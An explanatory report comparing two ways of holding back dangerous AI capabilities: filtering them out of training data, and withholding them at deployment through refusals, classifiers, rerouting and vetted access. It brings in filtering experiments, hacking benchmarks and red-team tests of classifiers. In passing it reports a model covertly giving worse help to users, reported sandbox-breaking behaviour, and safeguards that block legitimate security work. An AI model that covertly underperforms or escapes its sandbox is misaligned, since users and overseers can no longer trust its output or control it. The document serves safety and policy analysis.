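# Never training an AI capability versus withholding it at deployment

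## The two points at which a developer can hold a capability back

Developers of large AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, sometimes conclude that a model could do serious harm if misused. Much of the concern is about biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A developer can keep a dangerous capability from the public during training, by ensuring that the model never acquires it, or at deployment, by restricting who may use it and for what. If the developer only restricts use, the capability still exists in the model on the company's servers.

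In this debate, "capability" means whatever a model can do when someone prompts it competently or adapts it lightly, whether or not the developer allows that use.

### One model from data to release

Claude Mythos 5 is a useful example because Anthropic released it in two versions in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's technical report, describes how the company made and tested it.

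The earliest point at which a developer can leave a capability out is before training, by removing material on a chosen subject from the data. This is called data filtering. Anthropic collected public text from the internet with its own web crawler, added public and private datasets and text generated by other models, and cleaned the collection with methods that included removing duplicates and running classifiers. A developer can use the same process to remove material on a dangerous subject, such as papers on how viruses become more infectious.

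The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the collected text. What it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes pretraining as giving a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and later training as drawing them out in a form that people can use. If that is right, a developer that wants a model without some body of knowledge has to act before or during pretraining.

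Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. Part of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of data. Anyone who holds the weights can also do this. Another common part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the score for each attempt guides changes to the weights. Anthropic put Mythos 5 through substantial post-training and fine-tuning, aiming to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in the company's written constitution for its models.

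Developers can apply both kinds of restraint during post-training, which causes much of the confusion between them. Leaving hacking exercises out of reinforcement learning may keep the model from ever becoming good at hacking, whereas training it to refuse requests for help with hacking changes its answers but not its skill.

Anthropic saved snapshots of Mythos 5 during training and tested them. For much of the weapons testing it used a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards that make the model decline harmful requests. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation, and it can take considerable effort. In one exercise, Anthropic teamed six biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to design a defence of rice crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general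 microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Without tests like this, a developer may not know what it has to hold back. Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons, though it acknowledged that it is hard to say with full confidence whether the model reaches that level.

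Anthropic's staff used the model extensively before its release. Anthropic released it as Claude Fable 5 for general use and as Mythos 5, at first only for vetted partners that defend critical software. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safety classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or answers and block or reroute those judged dangerous. When a classifier in Anthropic's apps flags a request about hacking, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

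### What separates the two kinds of restraint

*Leaving a capability out* means training a model so that it does not acquire the capability, either by removing data or by not training on the relevant tasks. *Withholding a capability* means that the model has the capability, but the developer lets only some people, or nobody, use it.

A customer may be unable to tell whether a developer never trained a capability or is withholding one that the model has. With its classifiers on, Fable 5 performs about as well on hacking tasks as Opus 4.8 does, so someone who tried only Fable 5 might reasonably conclude that Anthropic had never trained it to do better. Yet the weights contain the full hacking skill, along with biological capabilities. Anthropic admits that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting at the unguarded biological capabilities of Mythos 5, for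 instance by stealing the weights. If the stolen model lacked those capabilities, the thief would still have to build them.

A developer can try to leave a capability out of a model during training and fail. Rathi and Radford recount that OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English documents containing occasional scraps of French, and researchers could still get basic French out of it. A developer that fails must either withhold the capability at deployment or let people use it.

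A developer that leaves a capability out of training and later wants it will need money, time and data to add it. A developer that trains a capability but withholds it at deployment has to guard it, and risks harm and expense from theft, misuse and accidents.

Withholding also depends on control of the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run the model on their own machine and remove the classifiers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) notes this and adds that cheap fine-tuning can often undo post-training as well. For a developer that publishes its weights, never training the capability is therefore almost the only restraint that might last, though how long it lasts is an open question.

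The best-known version of this contrast comes from chemical engineering and predates AI. In 1974 a temporary pipe failed at a plant in Flixborough, England. According to NSPE, the American society of professional engineers, 40 tons of hot cyclohexane vapour escaped and exploded, killing 28 people. Until then, engineers had mostly controlled hazards by adding better procedures, interlocks, alarms, relief valves and emergency plans. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, noticed that the explosion was so large because an inefficient process had required the plant to keep a great deal of flammable material on site. Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz* traces his 1978 article, "What you don't have, can't leak", to this observation. The article argued for designing hazards out where possible, since protective equipment may fail or people may neglect it. Never training a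 capability follows Kletz's rule, while withholding it at deployment is like adding an alarm or a relief valve. The comparison slightly overstates the safety of leaving a capability out, because a model can piece together a dangerous ability from harmless material, whereas a plant that never buys cyclohexane has none. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists this problem among the limits of data filtering. It also warns that removing everything with a possible harmful use would badly degrade a model for medicine, science and security work.

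### This model, this company, the world

"They never trained it to do that" can mean that this model lacks the capability, that the company lacks it, or that nobody has it. People easily confuse these claims, which differ greatly in strength.

A company can leave a capability out of one model and keep it in another. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company intentionally avoided training that model on hacking tasks, while it kept Mythos 5, which is stronger at hacking. In September 2026 the company released Mythos 5.1, which it ranks, along with its general-access counterpart Fable 5.1, as having the strongest hacking capabilities overall of any model it has released. A developer can also produce versions with and without a capability from a single training run, by confining the dangerous knowledge to a few parameters and removing them before release.

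A company lacks a capability only if none of its models have it, including unreleased models, old snapshots and the versions it keeps for testing. This is much harder to achieve than keeping the capability out of one product, and a public statement about one product is no evidence that the company has achieved it.

A single developer can't control whether anyone else has the capability. Maiwald and colleagues warn that, without better safeguards, open-weight models might keep widening access to the leading models' dangerous capabilities a few months after those models come out. A company could meet the condition for all its own models, and a model with the same capability could still be available for public download before the year is over.

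How widely a capability needs to be absent depends on the danger. If the worry is a customer who misuses the product, only that product needs to lack the capability. If the worry is stolen weights or misuse by staff, all of the developer's models need to lack it, because a thief or an employee could use another model instead. An attacker who can choose among suppliers will lack the capability only if every supplier does.

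### Hard cases

Training a model to refuse withholds a capability rather than leaving it out, even though the refusal is learned in training and stored in the weights. The Frontier Model Forum observes that current safety training changes surface behaviour without altering the underlying capability, and that a few dozen examples of harmful requests with compliant answers are sometimes enough to undo it. Anthropic relied on much the same fact in its weapons testing of Mythos 5. It did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final model, but it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar, which would make little sense if refusal training removed those capabilities.

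A developer can erase some of a model's knowledge after training. The Forum groups erasure with data filtering, since both target what the model knows. Maiwald and colleagues separate it from methods that prevent a capability from forming, and note that a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning can restore the capability at negligible cost. That is light adaptation, so the model still has the capability and its developer is withholding it. An erasure that withstood serious fine-tuning should count as leaving the capability out. The boundary depends on how much computation it takes to restore the capability. It isn't sharp, because fine-tuning can also restore what filtering kept out, though that generally takes far more computation.

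A developer can restrict a finished model to its own staff. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, internally on 24 February 2026. According to hugobowne's notes on the system card, this followed a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, the first that Anthropic had required before internal use. The company later gave access only to partners, for defensive security work. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi counted it as the first model other than GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from the public entirely. The capability still existed, and employees could use it and thieves could try to steal the weights. A developer can also withhold a model from its staff. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* relays a report that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model to allow more testing and stronger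 monitoring.

Postponing a training run holds back everything the run would have produced, useful or dangerous, but only until the run begins. It therefore differs from both never training a capability and withholding it at deployment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes one such delay, in which Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January, before there was any model whose capabilities it could restrict.

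A model that lacks some knowledge but can look it up is harder to classify. Suppose a developer has filtered virology out of the training data, and a user connects the model to a search engine or pastes a virology manual into the prompt. The Frontier Model Forum warns that knowledge supplied this way can circumvent the filtering. Supplying a document is an ordinary part of competent prompting, so if the model can then carry out the dangerous task, it already had the capability and lacked only a few facts. Cutting off the search engine would then count as withholding the capability. If the model still fails with the manual because the task requires understanding or practice that training never supplied, the developer has left the capability out of training. Anthropic's biological testing of Mythos 5 is consistent with this distinction, since participants generally had web search and research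 tools to use with the model.

A common view is that a developer gives up a capability for good by never training it, but keeps it available by withholding it at deployment. Whether that is true depends first on whether the developer can reverse its choice, and how much money and effort that would take. It also matters whether the developer keeps holding back once customers and investors start to favour companies that hold back less, and how quickly a rival's release of the same capability weakens the effect of its restraint. Another question is whether anyone but the developer can check which choice it made, since a model without a capability and a model with a hidden one can look alike from outside.

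## Leaving a capability out of training: how it is done and what stays out

Researchers have tested data filtering in controlled experiments, training the same model with and without text on a chosen subject. The evidence on leaving out training tasks comes mostly from Anthropic's commercial models, where it is much harder to tell what leaving them out achieved.

### Removing documents

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, built a data filter and trained several models to see what knowledge it kept out. They targeted "biothreat proxy knowledge", facts about subjects such as virology and the genetic engineering of viruses. These facts are close to what someone building a biological weapon would need, but they are fairly harmless in themselves, so the team could publish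 its results.

The filter has two stages. In the first, a simple program searches every document for 6,178 listed terms. To make the list, the team had a language model pull technical keywords out of about 15,000 papers that experts had labelled as containing the target knowledge, then dropped keywords that were just as common in general biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of the listed terms go straight into the training data, as about 92% of web documents do.

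The rest go to a classifier, a small language model that the team trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents. It splits each document into chunks and estimates how likely each chunk is to contain the target knowledge. If any chunk scores above about 1%, the filter discards the whole document. The team uses the classifier because the word list is crude. The list caught about 98% of the target documents in the team's tests, but when those tests included ordinary web text, fewer than half of the documents it flagged contained the target knowledge.

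Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the data added 0.83% to the computation needed for training. Most of the data never reaches the classifier, which keeps the added computation low.

The team then trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included many more scientific papers and worked instructions. One model was trained on unfiltered data. The "strong" filter removed every document that the word list flagged. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but in the last 50 billion it kept flagged documents that the classifier judged harmless. The team also tried using both the word list and the classifier throughout. Every model had the same design and was trained on the same amount of text, so differences in their scores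 should come mainly from the filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test with four options per question, on which guessing scores 25%. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the team dropped the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer without being shown the others. The models scored as follows.

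| Filter | Target biology, multiple choice | Target biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

When the filtered models had to rate each answer separately, they scored about the same as guessing. On multiple choice, they kept around half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, though some of that may be skill at taking multiple-choice tests. To check whether the filtered models did badly because they had seen too few such tests, the team gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra practice. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them remained.

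The general scores barely changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, which is too little evidence to credit the filter with the gain.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach a filtered model false biology, using papers that another model had rewritten to be wrong. This didn't improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the model's score on the target questions. They suspect that text that merely sounded like biology helped the model guess.

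These were weak models, even for their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full test, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model only slightly larger, scores 72%. The questions also test factual recall, which is much less than being able to help someone in a laboratory.

In a similar experiment at Anthropic, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered examples. The filtered model scored 30.8% on questions about weapons-related knowledge, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered one.

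Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction. The two figures are consistent, because the 33% counts only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would earn:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

By the same formula, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* achieved a 42% reduction on the full WMDP-Bio test, where the score fell from 52.8% to 41.2%. The comparison is loose because the models and the mix of questions differed. A bigger problem is that Anthropic's unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so the experiment can't show how much filtering would lower the score of a model that would otherwise know the subject well.

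Chen and colleagues also compared several classifiers for filtering, testing them on documents written by a language model. The most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, but it was too expensive to run on all the data. A much smaller, fine-tuned model was nearly as good. When they added Sonnet as a second check on the smaller model, the score on the weapons questions rose slightly for a model trained on the filtered data. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the invented documents. A developer therefore has to take the expensive step of training a model on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works.

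It is hard to know how much companies filter the training data for their commercial models. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*: "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data for an open-weight model. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what several leading developers had published and found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result.

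### Removing single tokens

A filter that works on whole documents must either discard a long, useful document because of one dangerous paragraph or keep the paragraph with the rest. Rathi and Radford tried filtering individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have any dangerous capabilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep.

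No large collection of text with a label on every token existed, so the researchers made one. They used a tool that breaks down the activity inside one of Google's Gemma models into thousands of features, each with a short description such as "references to health and medical information", and picked out 600 medical features. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated at least one and stood next to a token that already counted. The second rule catches whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", where "insert" matters too. Running this process on all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to imitate it.

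They handled the flagged tokens in two ways. With masking, the model still reads the token but isn't trained to predict it. With removal, a blank placeholder replaces the token, so the model never sees it.

Rathi and Radford trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. At 521 million parameters, filtering tokens removed less knowledge of biology than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. Their largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology, and not noticeably worse on other subjects. When asked open questions about health, they mostly produced nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

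The paper's best-known figure is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown". Rathi and Radford measured how well a filtered model predicts medical text, then worked out how much training computation an unfiltered model would need to predict it equally well. The slowdown is the filtered model's training computation divided by that amount. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal, it was more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering.

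Restoring the medical knowledge would take far less than 7,000 times the original training computation, because the filtered model can be fine-tuned on medical text. The 7,000 figure is also based on how well a model predicts text, which is only a rough guide to what it can do. It may be imprecise too, because the training runs spanned only about two orders of magnitude in computation. A ratio of 7,000 therefore seems to depend on extending the unfiltered models' trend well below the smallest model.

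The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, and this trend is more informative than the exact number. If it continued, filtering would work best on the large models that cause the most concern. Rathi and Radford warn that it might not continue, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses. Even their largest model was small by commercial standards, so whether the trend holds for commercial models is still unknown.

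When researchers deliberately added errors to their classifier's labels, filtering became much less effective, and the first few errors did the most harm. A developer can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious from the training data, but the model then gets somewhat worse at everything.

### Leaving out the training tasks

Developers have used the other method mainly for hacking. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that Anthropic experimented with reducing some of that model's hacking capabilities "differentially" during training, meaning without reducing its other skills. Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on a programming benchmark, up from its predecessor's 53.4%. The article gives no measurement of how much hacking skill was removed, so it's unclear whether the experiment worked.

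Anthropic took a simpler approach with the next two models in the series, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and left hacking tasks out of their training. Opus 5 was still much better at hacking than Opus 4.8, which the company attributes to the model being more capable in general.

Anthropic's main illustration is a test it built called OSS-Fuzz. The model gets an entry point into widely used open-source software and has to find a weakness without hints about its location, then develop a way to exploit it. The test has about 830 entry points from 228 projects. Causing a memory error that crashes the program scores 0.2. Scores rise with the model's control over the program's memory, up to 1.0 for taking over the program's execution.

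On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of the 830 targets and Mythos 5 on 80%. These results suggest that they find vulnerabilities about equally often, though a crash is enough to count. Opus 5 earned the full score on 4 targets and Mythos 5 on 13. Both counts are so small that OSS-Fuzz alone is weak evidence of a gap in writing exploits. Other tests in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 provide more evidence. The company ran all of these tests with the safeguards off.

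| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a full takeover | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench (Chrome's JavaScript engine): full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Mythos 5 is ahead in every row, but by very different margins. The UK AI Security Institute found hardly any gap. In its tests on simulated networks, early versions of Opus 5 completed an attack on one company network from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts. On a better-defended network, Opus 5 got one step further than any previous model but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once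 they had a way in.

Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 can't show whether leaving hacking tasks out of training kept Opus 5 behind at writing exploits, because the two models differ in other ways. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. It is also behind Mythos 5 at long, autonomous biology research, so part of the gap in exploits may exist because Mythos 5 is better at long, difficult work. A controlled test would require training Opus 5 twice, once with hacking tasks and once without, the kind of comparison O'Brien and Chen made with their filtered data.

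Anthropic left hacking tasks out of training for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but the number of working Firefox exploits still rose about sixfold, from 22 with Opus 4.8 to 131 with Opus 5.

The omission may still have had a practical benefit. Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to step in about 85% less often than those on Fable 5, so customers who write ordinary software would be interrupted far less. That figure measures how often the classifiers step in, not how dangerous the model is. The main change described in the system card is that the classifiers let Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers often need to do, but block Fable 5 from doing so. Anthropic relaxed the rule for finding vulnerabilities, where Opus 5 had nearly caught up with Mythos 5, and kept it for exploits, where Opus 5 was weaker.

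### Why facts stay out and skills come back

The filters and Opus 5 had such different results largely because they aimed at different kinds of capability. The outcome of a particular experiment on a virus may appear in only a handful of papers. If the developer removes those papers, the model can't work out the outcome, however capable it is. Writing an exploit, by contrast, takes an understanding of how programs use memory, an ability to read unfamiliar code, and persistence after repeated failures, all of which a model learns from ordinary programming. To keep exploits out, a developer would have to make the model a worse programmer, which few customers would want.

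Earlier researchers filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to talk into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues attacked one of these models themselves and found much the same. To explain this, they suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but not on tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to go along with a harmful request, because those require no special facts. They present this as speculation, but it fits Opus 5 well if general skills are grouped with tendencies.

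Filters are also inherently biased towards removing facts. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects tokens about medicine, while the ideal filter would remove the tokens that make a model better at medicine. Some of those tokens may not mention medicine at all. For a subject like hacking, where much of the useful training data is ordinary code, the two sets of tokens could differ greatly.

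Most of the capabilities that worry developers combine specialised knowledge with general skill. Making a biological weapon takes specialised facts, but also laboratory sense and the ability to work out why something failed. Anthropic reports significant gains from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 on its automated tests of chemical and biological capabilities, where Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5. Filtering the training data might have kept some facts out of either model, but it probably couldn't have prevented the part of the improvement that came from better reasoning. If so, filtering will do less to limit the danger as models improve, even if it removes the same facts each time.

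### When the user supplies the missing facts

As the Frontier Model Forum warned, a user can get around filtering by pasting in the missing material or letting the model search for it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers from their target subject. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one.

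O'Brien has since become more pessimistic about filtering. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, he worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution for open-weight models, even though an attacker can provide the missing material in the prompt or fine-tune the model on it. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable.

O'Brien and colleagues partly answer this by noting that if a search tool can find the dangerous material, so can the person using it, and the model then adds little. This seems right for isolated facts, but less so for a strong model that can read fifty papers and combine them into a plan. The experiment doesn't show how well a filtered model would do that, because the team designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert who has the abstract. It shows only that a filtered model can find an answer on a page, which someone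 who had never studied biology could also do without knowing how to work in a laboratory.

Developers can also combine filtering with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing on harmful subjects. When O'Brien and colleagues did this, the models did badly on the questions even when given the answers. But circuit breaking withholds a capability rather than leaving it out of training. When the team both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, every combination of defences failed.

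The objection has less force when the model runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer controls the search tool and can read the prompts. Rathi and Radford add that a model working with unfamiliar material has to reason about it at length, which gives safety classifiers more text to check. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the research, describes a filtered model's ability to use what it reads as an advantage, because a company could keep sensitive biology in a separate database and let the model search it only for trusted users. Vetted scientists would then get most of the benefit of that knowledge, though the weights would contain little of it.

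### What else the filter removes

Filtering can also remove useful knowledge that is closely related to the dangerous kind. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* included "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "t4 dna ligase", an enzyme common in genetics laboratories. The strong filter discarded any document containing at least two listed terms, so it must have removed a good deal of ordinary medical research along with the target papers.

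The word list removed nearly a tenth of the documents, yet most scores hardly changed, which surprised EleutherAI. The group concluded that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much. That may be too optimistic, because the general tests cover common sense, reading and dozens of school and university subjects, so a model could become useless to a virologist with barely any change in its scores. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the missing data could affect their models in ways that standard tests don't show.

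When researchers did test subjects closely related to the one they filtered out, they found some damage. Chen and colleagues report that harmless chemistry and biology suffered most when their filter was too aggressive, although they saw no significant drop at the threshold they finally chose. Rathi and Radford's token filter made their models slightly worse at biology. Better filters should reduce this loss, but they can't eliminate it, because some facts about how a virus spreads are useful for making both vaccines and weapons.

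A model might need to understand a dangerous subject in order to recognise it and refuse to help. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions while answering everything else. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many harmless ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This is enough for refusing a whole subject, but the model struggles to distinguish parts of that subject, so a developer couldn't easily train it to discuss neurology but refuse questions about infectious disease.

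## Withholding a capability the model already has

A developer that leaves dangerous knowledge in a model can separate harmful requests from harmless ones more precisely than one that filters that knowledge out. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, will look for vulnerabilities in a program's source code but not in compiled programs. Anthropic makes this distinction because defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often don't.

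Developers restrict a capable model in five main ways, listed here from loosest to strictest. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen its traffic with safety classifiers, reroute dangerous requests to a weaker model, give the full capability only to vetted customers, or keep the model inside the company. Most developers combine several of these.

### From refusal to no release

Refusal training stops most people who simply ask for harmful help. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, with no other safeguards, on harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, and 94.7% of its responses were harmless. With the written instructions Anthropic adds in its own app, the figure rose to 99.5%. The model rarely refused legitimate requests on the same subjects, rejecting none without those instructions and 0.34% with them.

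Refusals do worse against people who try to get around them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of a set of such attempts to get hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would get through at least once about 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a developer needs more than refusals.

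Refusals are stored in the weights, so removing them takes more training or a second version of the model, such as the helpful-only one that Anthropic uses for testing. New training can also change refusals by accident. Fable 5.1 scored almost two points lower than Opus 5 on harmful requests, mostly because it tended to decline questions about illegal drugs but then add related practical detail.

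Safety classifiers can stop a request even if the model would have answered it. They can also stop legitimate requests, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on false alarms.

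The figure is also an average over all customers, and security specialists probably fare much worse. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5's safeguards sent his routine incident response and forensics work to the weaker model, according to a copy of the report on longform.social.

A developer can loosen a classifier without retraining the model behind it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

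Rerouting makes a block less frustrating, since the customer still gets an answer, though from an older model. It withholds only the capabilities that the older model lacks, so a developer can relax the restriction by choosing a stronger fallback. Fable 5 sent both hacking and biology requests to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2 still sends hacking requests to Opus 4.8 but sends biology requests to Opus 5, which did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests. The change probably helps biologists, but more of the protection now has to come from Opus 5's own safeguards.

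The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers should compare this arrangement with having only Opus, because Anthropic was never going to offer everyone an unrestricted Mythos. That is a fair reply to most complaints about rerouting, but it offers little to someone like Lee, who gets Opus for most of his work either way.

Customers can plan around a restriction only if they know about it. At first, Fable 5 gave deliberately worse help with building advanced AI systems without telling users. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and Anthropic quickly switched to refusing or rerouting such requests openly. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic also limited the model's gains in some of these skills during training, so it now partly leaves out a capability it had previously only withheld.

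Vetted access gives the full capability to approved customers and keeps it from everyone else. Legitimate users have to apply and wait, and some don't qualify. Anthropic runs separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. It also lets business customers outside these programmes use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. These customers benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws but can't prompt it freely.

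The developer can widen or cut off access quickly, but it doesn't always make that decision. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 over safety concerns. The government lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added classifiers that blocked more hacking tasks. Access to Mythos 5 returned later, for a smaller group.

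Withholding a model from everyone outside the company prevents all outside misuse, but it also prevents all outside benefit, including to defenders who could have used the model to fix their software. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes two unreleased successors to Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff were already using the stronger one heavily in August. A developer could give customers access to such a model almost immediately, but making that access safe takes longer. Anthropic gave a small group access to Mythos Preview in April and needed about two months to build safeguards that it considered strong enough for the general release of Fable 5.

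### One request, two customers

Suppose a customer gives Fable 5 a bug that crashes a web browser and asks for a working exploit. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes how that later version screens such requests. A simple detector, called a probe, reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A language model trained as a classifier then checks the flagged traffic, and the combined results of the probe and classifier determine whether the conversation is blocked.

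The system should catch a request for a browser exploit, switch to Opus 4.8, and notify the customer of the switch. Opus 4.8 could do some damage itself without safeguards. Drawing on its system card, CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reports that, without safeguards, Opus 4.8 could reproduce nearly 80% of known vulnerabilities in real open-source projects from a general description of the weakness. With safeguards, it reproduced 1%. The customer will therefore probably get a refusal or some general advice, and even if Opus 4.8's safeguards failed, the customer would have access only to the weaker model's skill.

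If a vetted security company sends the same request to Mythos 5, the model tries to write the exploit. The weights and the price are the same, but Anthropic has lifted the cyber safeguards. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 wrote about ten times as many working exploits as Opus 4.8, and that difference is roughly what Anthropic withholds from the ordinary customer.

Anthropic keeps both customers' traffic for 30 days to look for misuse spread over many requests. It can also lift the restrictions one subject at a time. Under the biology programme it announced at launch, Anthropic would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for vetted researchers, but their requests for browser exploits would still go to Opus 4.8.

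OpenAI made a similar split with Astra in September 2026. It concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced hacking capabilities at first. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI's published hacking results for Astra come from that level of access, so they overstate what an ordinary customer can get the model to do.

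OpenAI uses refusals and classifiers, investigates suspicious accounts afterwards, and makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky. It also monitors Astra for signs of actions its user never authorised. These checks can pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

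### How well the classifiers hold

Anthropic hired outside companies to attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards before release. The companies were looking partly for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on many different tasks. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on two kinds of task.

| Tester | What it tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests, aimed at exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and no universal jailbreak |
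| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that could serve as a weapon |
| Gray Swan, code | 24 files, each with a known vulnerability | No working exploit |
| Gray Swan, questions | 100 harmful questions and 100 with both good and bad uses | Useful information on 2 of the second 100 |

These are good results, with some qualifications. In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions the testers ended up with a working exploit, though the decisive parts didn't come from Fable 5.1. Seventy-four hours is very little compared with what a criminal group or a state could spend. Testers had spent over 1,000 hours on a bug bounty for Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, yet the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

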